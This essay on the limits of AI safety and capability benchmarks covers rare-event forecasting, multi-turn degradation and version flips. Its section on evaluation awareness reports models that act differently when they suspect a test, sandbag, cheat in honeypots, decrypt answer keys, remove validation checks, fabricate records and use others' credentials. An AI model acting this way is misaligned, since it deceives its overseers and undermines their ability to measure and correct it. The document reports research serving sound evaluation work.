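To check the method, they generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 topics in chemical and biological misuse. They used small sets of prompts to forecast the risk of the worst prompt in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), which implies that a minority of forecasts missed by far more. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

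Using more test prompts reduced the average error from about 2 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to about 1.3 with 1,000. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate leads to false alarms and wasted auditing. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so in their tests the method tended to overestimate the risk.

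### When the tail changes shape

The forecast assumes that test prompts and deployed prompts come from the same source, and that the highest scores continue along the same line beyond the range of the test. In this comparison, Jones and colleagues tested deployments of at most 90,000 prompts, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows how the second assumption can fail. If one prompt in a hundred million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts. The tail can also bend away from the line without any new kind of prompt. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly.

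They tested the method on toxic prompts that real users had sent to a chatbot, and measured risk as the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues, by contrast, had found that forecasts on generated prompts tended to overestimate the risk. One plausible reason for the difference is that each generated set came from a single instruction, so it contained fewer unusual prompts than a collection of real messages. A developer should therefore check the forecast on its own users' prompts before relying on it to err on the high side.

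Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the line predicts its worst cases. On the toxic prompts, a light version of this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2 and changed ordinary answers very little. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for instance by moving a harmful passage later in the reply, so evaluators need a second measure that the training never used.

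### One success or every success

Repeated use also changes what a success rate means. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If every try independently succeeds with probability r, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

pass^k = r^k

With r = 90%, pass@8 is over 99.99% and pass^8 is 43%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run tests and keep the attempt that works, or an attacker who needs only one success. Pass^k suits a company whose agent must handle the same kind of refund correctly every time. A benchmark score of 90% is lower than the programmer's chance of getting a working attempt in eight tries, and higher than the company's chance of handling eight refunds in a row without a mistake.

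Tries are often not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. An average of 90% can conceal very different patterns:

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | over 99.99% | 58% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Using the average in the formulas overstates the chance that repeated tries will produce at least one success or at least one failure. If Olmo had the same 0.3% chance of giving a harmful answer to every StrongREJECT request, 10,000 tries would have produced a harmful answer to practically all of the requests, but they produced one for only 17.9%.

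Tries can also affect one another. An agent that misreads a file early in a session may repeat the mistake in every later step, and a service outage can make many sessions fail together. But a user who notices an error may prevent the next one. An evaluator can avoid the formula by running each task eight times and counting the tasks that succeed every time. Separate runs won't show how errors spread within one session, though.

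### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Most benchmarks put everything the model needs into one message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and Hayashi tested what happens when the same information arrives gradually. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces, with the general request first and one detail in each later piece. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each format, across six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems.

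Scores fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original scores, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The one-message benchmarks therefore overstated how well these models would do in conversations where users give instructions gradually.

They also ranked some models in the wrong order. These are the results for tasks where the model had to write commands for other software:

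| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% | 36.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 62.9% |

A customer who chose Gemini over Llama for its 3-point lead would have been 35 points worse off in conversations of this kind.

Models often answered before they had enough information, guessed at the missing details and then kept their guesses when the actual details arrived. In a smaller test of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem. Repeating all the details in a final message helped. GPT-4o scored 93.0% with the whole instruction, 59.1% with the instruction in pieces and 76.6% with the pieces and a recap. A real product can't easily add the recap, since there is no way to tell in advance which message will be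 the last.

Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the decline to inconsistency. They define *aptitude* as a model's 90th-percentile score over its ten runs and *unreliability* as the gap between that score and the 10th-percentile score. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The scoring explains part of this contrast. Four of the six tasks mark answers only right or wrong, so a model that solves an instruction in two to eight of its ten runs gets an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The small drop in aptitude therefore shows that models could still succeed some of the time, much as pass@k would, but not that they kept nearly all of their ability.

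Laban and Hayashi think their experiment understates the problem, because the simulated users stayed on topic and eventually supplied every detail. Each conversation also stopped as soon as the model answered correctly, so the model had several chances. However, few people reveal exactly one fact per message, and a real user might object to a bad guess sooner. All fifteen models are also at least a year old.

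Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the drop differently. They argue that the model misunderstands what the user wants, rather than lacking the ability to do it, and that a method aimed at this misunderstanding recovers much of the loss across several models. If they are right, a better harness could reduce the loss without a new model. The *SymptomAI* trial supports this view, since its chatbots diagnosed patients more accurately when required to ask questions first.

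### Distractions and doubts

Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations that add no new requirements at all. Their software turns an existing benchmark question into a short conversation in one of two ways:

- **A simulated user:** earlier messages suggest the person's first language, education, insurance status or manner of speaking.
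- **A bait:** an extra message suggests a wrong answer, states something false, adds distracting context or asks "Are you sure?"

The correct answer stays the same, so a stable model should do equally well. Kondrup and colleagues report the *degradation rate*, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong, and the *flip rate*, the share of all questions whose result changes in either direction. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then gets 12 of those wrong and 10 of the others right. Its score falls by only 2 points, but its degradation rate is 15% and its flip rate is 22%.

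Performance fell considerably on three of the four benchmarks. On HealthBench, distracting context turned 27.2% of good answers into bad ones, and the simulated users in some cases produced degradation rates above 17%. A score from the original questions would therefore overstate how well the system performs for people who chat before asking or who question the reply.

Some of this instability would appear without any distraction. The researchers ran the models at a fairly random setting (a temperature of 0.7) and report no comparison in which they asked the original question again. A model with a 90% chance of success on every question would show a degradation rate of 10% and a flip rate of 18% between two identical tests. The researchers averaged over five runs, which makes the estimates steadier but doesn't remove this baseline.

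The samples were also small, with 100 questions from HealthBench, 100 requests from StrongREJECT and 15 AIME problems. For StrongREJECT, an automated judge confirmed that the altered conversation kept the original task in 35% of cases, compared with at least 93% for the other benchmarks. The researchers attribute this partly to the judge refusing to read harmful requests. Until someone checks those conversations, the safety results are much weaker evidence than the medical ones.

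StabilityBench also has a version that applies one randomly chosen alteration to each question. This version takes no more resources to run than the original benchmark, so developers have little reason to test only isolated questions.

### How much harm a failure does

Even an accurate count of failures doesn't show how severe they are. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on binary results such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. The review also found that 68% of the benchmarks tested only single-turn exchanges.

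Severity matters most for rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100 uses and costs $1,000 has the same expected cost, $10 per use, as one that happens once in 100,000 uses and costs $1 million. A test of 1,000 prompts would show the $1,000 failure about ten times but have only a 1% chance of showing the $1 million failure.

Yu and colleagues propose measuring risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, as safety engineers do. For likelihood, they start by adjusting a benchmark's failure rate for how often users make the kind of request it tests:

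calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence of the request

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of benchmark requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. In a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% hate or toxicity. Multiplying the failure rates by these shares gives an estimated 1 failure per 100,000 requests for self-harm and 7 for hate or toxicity. The benchmark failure rate for hate or toxicity is only about twice that for self-harm, but the estimated failures in use are about six times as frequent. Self-harm could still be the higher priority, because one bad reply about it may do more damage than several insults.

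They then multiply by severity in an example about copyright. GPT-4 Turbo failed in 0.6% of the relevant tests, about 1% of requests were of the kind tested, and perhaps 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action. With 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of about $31,600, the expected cost is roughly $14,000 a year. A company can compare that figure with the price of a better filter instead of dismissing a failure rate below 1% as negligible.

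Both halves of the product are hard to estimate. Past conversations may not represent future users, and attackers change their requests when they find a weakness. Errors also multiply, so if each of five inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 243. In the copyright example, raising only the damages to a high but plausible $2.9 million increases the expected cost to about $1.3 million. Yu and colleagues call the calculation an illustration, not a prediction fit for a deployment decision.

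Severity involves value judgements as well as missing data. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had experts convert four levels of severity into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Other experts might choose different weights, which would change the totals. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as high. This was mostly because the estimate assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of these users and Claude 3%. The estimate is useful to a regulator deciding which product to examine first, but not to a parent choosing between them.

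A pass rate also depends on judgements about severity and prevalence, since it gives every failure the same weight and every kind of request the frequency it has in the test. Publishing the failure rate, prevalence and severity separately, each with a range, would let readers replace the estimates they doubt. For the rarest and worst failures, the ranges may be too wide to determine whether a model is safe enough, but they will show which estimate needs better evidence.

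## Whether the model recognises that it is being tested

A model can often tell a test from real use. In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment (how far models behave as their developers intend), OpenAI lists some of the clues: inconsistent replies from tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Models recognise tests often and seldom mistake real work for a test, so recognition biases a score whenever it changes behaviour. With Y as the rate of misbehaviour, the two-condition gap formula becomes

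gap = [recognition in use − recognition in test] × [Y(recognised) − Y(not recognised)]

Suppose a model recognises 70% of tests and mistakes 15% of real sessions for tests. If it breaks a rule in 5% of the sessions it thinks are tests and 15% of the others, it will break the rule 8% of the time in the test and 13.5% of the time in use. Safety researchers have long feared this case, in which a model behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching. If the 5% and 15% are reversed, the rate will be 12% in the test and 6.5% in use, so the model is safer than it looks. An evaluator who knows only the recognition rates can't tell whether the test score is too high or too low an estimate of how often the model breaks the rule in use.

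### Detecting a test, saying so and acting on it

In 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models detect tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from evaluations and half from deployment. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The human baseline on the agent transcripts was 0.996, so the clues in them must have been fairly obvious.

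That experiment doesn't show how often models think about tests unprompted, because asking a model whether a transcript is a test raises the idea. Some models also took the question itself as a clue, and all of them guessed "test" too often.

A model's written reasoning is better evidence of spontaneous recognition, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an intermediate version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or recognised just as many and mentioned fewer.

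Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, encountered the same ambiguity. They studied *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, whether or not it is in a test. One of their scenarios, Log Falsification, pushes an agent to alter records that exceed a limit. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its capability training metagamed in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released o3, the rates were 2.7% and 0.7%. The training between these two versions may have taught the model to behave well for good reasons, or to keep quiet about graders.

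A keyword search can miss references to oversight even in written reasoning. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for outside oversight, and the researchers spotted these uses only after extensive manual review.

Recognition rates also vary with the scenario, so a developer can't measure the rate on one test and apply it to another. During o3's capability training, the share of alignment tests in which the model mentioned an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training included no alignment scenarios. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. In another scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Over training, the model reasoned about the evaluation much more often in this version, but not in one where a low score would block deployment.

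Anthropic tries to measure whether recognising a test affects what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure in the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit, using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge model then scores, from 1 to 10, how far the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

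cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The objection matters because the 43% could consist mostly of choices that recognition made safer, or mostly of choices that it made worse. A judge who finds a link between recognition and a choice also doesn't know what the model would have done in the same situation if it had not recognised the test.

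### Six models that did worse in the test

On 3 November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen published *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which directly compares how agents behave in tests and in use. The paper studies how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Its evaluation, Respecting Warnings, has the same name as a section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the results probably bear on a test that OpenAI uses for its releases.

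The researchers measured behaviour in use by taking comparable situations from de-identified logs of OpenAI's Codex. They matched cases on the decision involved, such as whether an agent heeds a warning, and compared each model's success rate in the evaluation with its rate in production. They describe the matching as approximate.

All six models did worse in the evaluation, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to study figures reported by the news site Infobae. The evaluation therefore understated how often these models respect warnings in real work.

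The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. The production figures here are far higher, perhaps because a warning in the middle of a task looks like a trap.

Success depended heavily on how a model interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the objective was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The overall success rate was 46.1%. The wrong guess probably lowers success so much because an agent should ignore instructions planted by an attacker, so one that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction will carry on despite it.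 Schoen and Nitishinskaya had described a similar mistake in March, in which a model correctly identifies an alignment test but wrongly concludes that following every instruction will earn the reward.

The largest gaps occurred in the models that most often named an incorrect objective. Wrong guesses could produce this pattern. Suppose two models respect 20% of warnings when they suspect prompt injection and 60% otherwise. In use, both wrongly suspect it in 5% of cases, so each respects 58% of warnings. In the evaluation, one wrongly suspects it in 30% of attempts and scores 48%, while the other does so in 60% and scores 36%. Their scores differ by 12 points even though they behave identically in use.

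Wrong guesses may not account for the whole gap in the real study. If all attempts had succeeded as often as those with the correct objective, the overall rate would have risen by 15.2 points. That is more than the smallest gap but less than half the largest. The gain would be greater for a model that guesses wrong more often than average.

The evaluation was still somewhat useful for comparing models. OpenAI's December post reports that models with better evaluation scores also tended to do better in production. But the gaps differed by as much as 27.2 points between models, so two models with scores closer than that could be ranked in the wrong order. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that a sample of six models limits their conclusions. Even if the scores were uninformative, six models would show a rank correlation of 0.77 or more about 5% of the time.

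### Separating recognition from other differences

Warnings in deployment may be clearer than those in the evaluation, or the surrounding tasks may be easier. Matching on the type of decision doesn't remove these differences. The link between inferring the objective and obeying the warning also doesn't prove that one caused the other. A clearly worded warning could make a model more likely to do both, even if inferring the objective had no effect on obedience.

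Write S(prompts, beliefs) for the success rate with a given set of prompts and a given pattern of beliefs about testing. The gap then splits into two parts:

S(use, use) − S(test, test) = [S(use, use) − S(test, use)] + [S(test, use) − S(test, test)]

The first bracket is the effect of ordinary differences between the prompts. The second is the effect of the model's beliefs, with the test prompts held fixed. Both contain S(test, use), the success rate on test prompts of a model that suspects a test only as often as it does in real work. Researchers can't get that rate from existing records, because the test prompts themselves affect how often the model suspects a test. They have to change the model's belief and run the same tests again.

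Hsu and Arnesen added statements to the evaluation. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the correct objective raised success substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it substantially. Because only the statement changed, easier tasks or clearer warnings can't explain the result.

The first statement's lack of effect is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models already recognised most of the tests. If a model recognises 70% of tests and recognition changes its success rate by 10 points, announcing the test every time would move the average by only 3 points. The other statements may exaggerate the effect of a model's own guesses, because telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to instructing it to respect them. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about the objective can change a score,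 but weaker evidence that those beliefs caused most of the gap between evaluation and production.

Telling the model that it is being tested also moves its beliefs further from those it has in deployment. Estimating the second bracket instead requires making the model less suspicious without changing the test.

### Evidence that recognition makes models look safer

Anthropic came close to making that change with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of the results, some of the features that grew stronger over training related to "fake or suspicious content" and to "rationalism and AI safety". When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned a test in 0% to 40% of cases, down from 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1%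 and 9%. If the model behaves in real use as it did with these features suppressed, the original test understated its misbehaviour by 1 to 9 percentage points.

However, suppressing a feature can affect more than whether the model recognises a test. If the feature responds to suspicious content, suppressing it may also make the model less able to detect harmful requests. The model would then misbehave more even if recognising the test had no effect on its behaviour. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount helps to show how much of the change is a side effect of altering the model.

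Schoen and colleagues' 2025 study, a collaboration between Apollo Research and OpenAI, also found the feared effect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya recount that o3 occasionally remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this awareness caused it to misbehave less often.

The same study trained models not to scheme, that is, not to pursue hidden goals while appearing cooperative. Longterm Wiki reports that the training reduced o3's scheming but raised its evaluation awareness from 2.3% to 4.5%. If those percentages included every time o3 recognised a test, the increase could explain at most 2.2 percentage points of the reduction in scheming, even if every newly recognised test turned a bad action into a good one. Recognition that o3 did not express could explain more.

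A recent informal experiment found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a *honeypot*, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The newer model therefore appears to cheat about an eighth as often as its predecessor when the line is included, but about 60% as often when it is not. The work took a couple of days and covered only one environment, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

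peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider benchmark of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task that was not a honeypot, a TerminalBench 4.0 problem with exploitable flaws. peralice suspects that it lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and differs mainly in how it treats recognisable traps. If so, most of its 20-point advantage on the honeypots reflects recognition rather than honesty.

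The line about a benchmark had a large effect on Fable 5.2, while Hsu and Arnesen's announcement of an evaluation had no significant effect. The different models and tasks may fully explain this. The wording may matter too, since "agent behaviour" suggests that the test concerns conduct as well as task completion.

### When a grader makes behaviour worse

Training can also make a model behave worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic's Qi and colleagues, who deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The relevant ones were malformed or impossible tasks that tend to reward cheating.

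The resulting model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. On alignment tests without grading, it was no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the open internet. The researchers could get it to do these things by telling it in a prompt that it would be graded and putting a visible grader in its environment.

A safety test that mentions grading would therefore overstate how dangerous this model is to ordinary users, but a test without grading would understate the risk in work that resembles its training, such as coding against automated checks. Sonnet 4.5 and o3 behaved better when they recognised a test, whereas this model behaved worse. That difference makes sense if each model does what it expects a grader to reward. If so, an evaluator needs to know what the model expects a grader to reward, and can't assume that it will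 behave better when it suspects a test.

### Recognition in capability tests

A model that recognises a capability test can sometimes find the answer key. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 recognised the test and decrypted its answers. This differs from contamination during the test, in which leaked answers turn up in a model's search results. Ordinary research questions have no answer key to decrypt, so counting decrypted answers as successes would overstate how well the model finds information for users.

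The opposite error can occur in tests of dangerous capabilities, which would understate the danger if a model sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says a model might do this to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A person could also instruct the model to underperform.

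o3 provides a small example from an artificial setting. In the scenario where a high score would block deployment, the rate of misaligned actions rose from 1.7% at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model, according to Schoen and Nitishinskaya. Metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period. Since that scenario tells the model about the consequences, it shows that o3 would sometimes underperform when given a reason, not how often it would look for such a reason in an ordinary test.

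### What developers report and what they can do

Anthropic's models seem to be recognising tests more often, since Mythos 5.2's 43% was higher than its predecessors' figures. According to OpenAI's December post, the alignment evaluations in the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) include tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users or exceed their permissions. A model's guess about the objective could affect all of these results.

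According to Longterm Wiki, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 "so strong" that it could not properly assess the model's alignment. Anthropic still uses its evaluations, but according to Kumari, it acknowledges in its Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its methods of measuring recognition are imperfect. Models may also understand how they are monitored better than researchers think, which would weaken confidence that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring.

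One response is to make tests more realistic. Longterm Wiki reports that the realism classifier in Petri 2.0, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, reduced evaluation awareness by 47.3%. In the example at the start of this section, a reduction of that size would lower recognition in the test from 70% to about 37%. The error would fall from 5.5 points to about 2.2, assuming recognition affects behaviour as much as before in the tests the model still recognises.

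OpenAI combines fixed evaluations with observations of models during training and in real use, including its own internal use. Real work contains few artificial clues that could suggest a test, but rare failures may take a long time to appear, and monitors miss some of them. When safeguards block an action, researchers cannot be sure what the model would have done next. OpenAI's findings from internal use may also not apply to customers, because they reflect how its researchers work.

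It also gives auditor agents large computing budgets to look for misbehaviour. An auditor changes the task or environment, then adapts its next attempt to the model's response. Auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Such a search can uncover failures that a fixed test misses, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because the auditor keeps changing the conditions until something goes wrong. The model may also recognise the audit as a test.

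*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that in simulations built from real conversations, models judge that they are being tested at a rate close to that in production. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool replies can still make a scenario look artificial.

Test environments also have to become more realistic as models improve, since an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Suppose a model and its successor both misbehave in 5% of the tests they recognise and 15% of those they don't. If the first recognises 40% of tests and the second 80%, misbehaviour in testing falls from 11% to 7%, even if the two models behave identically in use. OpenAI has started to track the difference between evaluation and production directly, which would help to show when misbehaviour fell only because the model recognised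 more tests.

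## Differences between versions that a score misses or invents

When a developer releases a new version of a model, or a cheaper compressed copy of an old one, customers also use the change in average benchmark score to decide whether to switch. The average can stay the same even when the model's behaviour changes a great deal, and a quirk in the test can cause a large change in the score.

### Gains and losses that cancel

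The flip rate, which *StabilityBench* reports for altered conversations, is also useful for comparing two versions of a model. Suppose both versions answer the same 1,000 questions. Both get 740 right, and both get another 140 wrong. The new version loses 60 answers that the old one got right and gains 60 that the old one got wrong. Accuracy is 80% for both versions, but the flip rate is 12%:

change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / questions

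flip rate = (gains + losses) / questions

The average understates change whenever a new version has both gains and losses. A company whose product relies on the 60 lost answers gets a worse system, but the score does not show this. An average can also hide differences within a single deployment, for example if a model misbehaves mainly in one kind of work.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a way to judge compressed models. Developers often cut running costs by *quantization*, which stores a model's internal numbers with fewer bits, and usually defend it by showing that accuracy hardly changes. Dutta and colleagues compared six kinds of quantization with the original 16-bit models on seven tests. Accuracy differed by at most about 2%, but up to 13.6% of results flipped. Only one method, which rounded the model's weights to 8 bits and kept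 its intermediate values at 16, caused almost no flips.

Compression can correct some of a model's answers as well as spoil others, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers and only one right one, because the model's wrong answers tend to be close calls. Compression slightly disturbs the probability that the model gives each option, which mostly changes answers where the top two options were nearly tied. With one 4-bit method, Llama2-70b changed 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 13.2% of its wrong ones. On a test with 500 of each, those rates would spoil 25 right answers and change 66 wrong ones. If the changed wrong answers landed at random on the other three options, 22 would become right. If the model had started with 700 right answers out of 1,000, the same rates would give 35 losses and only 13 gains. For gains to match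 losses at higher accuracy, changed wrong answers must land on the correct option more often than chance, and Dutta and colleagues report that they typically do.

Dutta and colleagues found mixed evidence that users would notice the flips. They had GPT-4 grade open-ended answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations. The 16-bit Llama2-70b scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. However, the version that scored 7.23 used the method that caused almost no flips, and two compressed versions of the smaller Llama2-13b scored about 0.3 higher than the original. The researchers attribute such improvements to noise in GPT-4's grading, which could also account for some of the losses. They describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

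Whether a flip is unwelcome depends on what the new version is for. A compressed copy should behave like the original, so flips in either direction are a bad sign. A successor is supposed to improve on the original, so its developer should report gains and losses separately.

### Telling real changes from chance

To test whether an average has really moved, statisticians compare the gains with the losses and ignore every question whose result stayed the same. If neither version is better overall, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how lopsided the flips are:

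z = (gains − losses) / √(gains + losses)

A z value beyond about ±2 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 60 gains and 60 losses, z is 0. With 70 gains and 40 losses in 1,000 questions, accuracy rises from 80% to 83% and z is 2.9. An evaluator who compared the two percentages as if they came from different sets of questions would get a z of only 1.7 and might dismiss a real gain.

McNemar's test doesn't show which individual flips are real, because two runs of the same version can also disagree. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) dealt with this by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. The table covers the 300 prompts in IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. The first four columns of numbers use one randomly chosen run per prompt.

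| Upgrade | Gains | Losses | z | Change in score, one run | Change in score, 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 42 | 19 | 2.9 | +7.7 points | +1.9 points |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | 25 | 47 | −2.6 | −7.3 points | −3.9 points |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | 32 | 31 | 0.1 | +0.3 points | −2.0 points |

A developer with only the single run would have reported a significant gain four times as large as the 50-run average, then a fall nearly twice as large as its 50-run average. GPT-5.5 probably scored high by chance in that run, which inflated both changes.

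Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times, no question passed this test. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the IFBench score fell by 2.0 points, while 10.7% of the prompts reliably improved and 13.3% reliably got worse. They compared three upgrades on each of three benchmarks and found reliable gains and losses in all nine comparisons. In the six where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions reliably got worse.

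One run per question would have revealed fewer than half of these changes. Of the 457 reliable changes across the nine comparisons, 207 appeared in the single runs as flips in the right direction, 18 appeared as flips in the wrong direction, and 232 did not appear as flips. A customer may see different rates on ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for these models.

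The results of an earlier study with fewer repetitions need more caution. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave small open models 2,000 questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, while the success rate changed by more than a set threshold on 21% and 28% of the questions, respectively. The threshold was the same for every question, and for Llama a shift of two successes in ten was enough to pass it. A question with an unchanged 50% success rate would shift by that much about half of the time. When Cacioli shuffled the version labels as a check, chance produced up to 229 improvements for Llama, compared with the 321 observed. For Qwen, the number of questions that got worse was within the range of chance. Some questions probably did improve while others got worse, as Xu and Wu found with a stricter method, but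 the 21% and 28% figures are likely too high.

The changes Cacioli found also differed by subject. Among questions that either version sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, Llama 3.1 did worse in physics and Qwen 3 did worse in law, while each improved in the other three subjects tested. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average score could have got a worse assistant.

Flips also become more common when accuracy falls, even if nothing else about the model has changed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) allows for this in a study of small quantized models. It takes the original model's answers to four-option questions and replaces each one with a random option with probability

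r = (original accuracy − quantized accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

This lowers the original model's accuracy to the quantized model's level, and the remaining flips serve as a baseline. For example, if accuracy falls from 60% to 53%, r is 0.2. The flips in this study came from reordering the options, not from a change of version, and quantization increased them no more than expected from the baseline.

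A model can change even when few of its answers flip. In *BEFORE THE FLIP* (2026), quantizing a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it shifted the margin between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no". Such a shift affects accuracy only if it is large enough to reverse an answer.

### Answers a model recognises but doesn't produce

A multiple-choice test supplies the right answer, while most users ask a question and expect the model to produce one. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested whether this difference hides damage from *pruning*, a form of compression that deletes some of a model's weights. They used a method called WANDA to remove half of the weights of Qwen3-8B, and tracked the same questions before and after:

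1. They took 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a set of questions about short passages.
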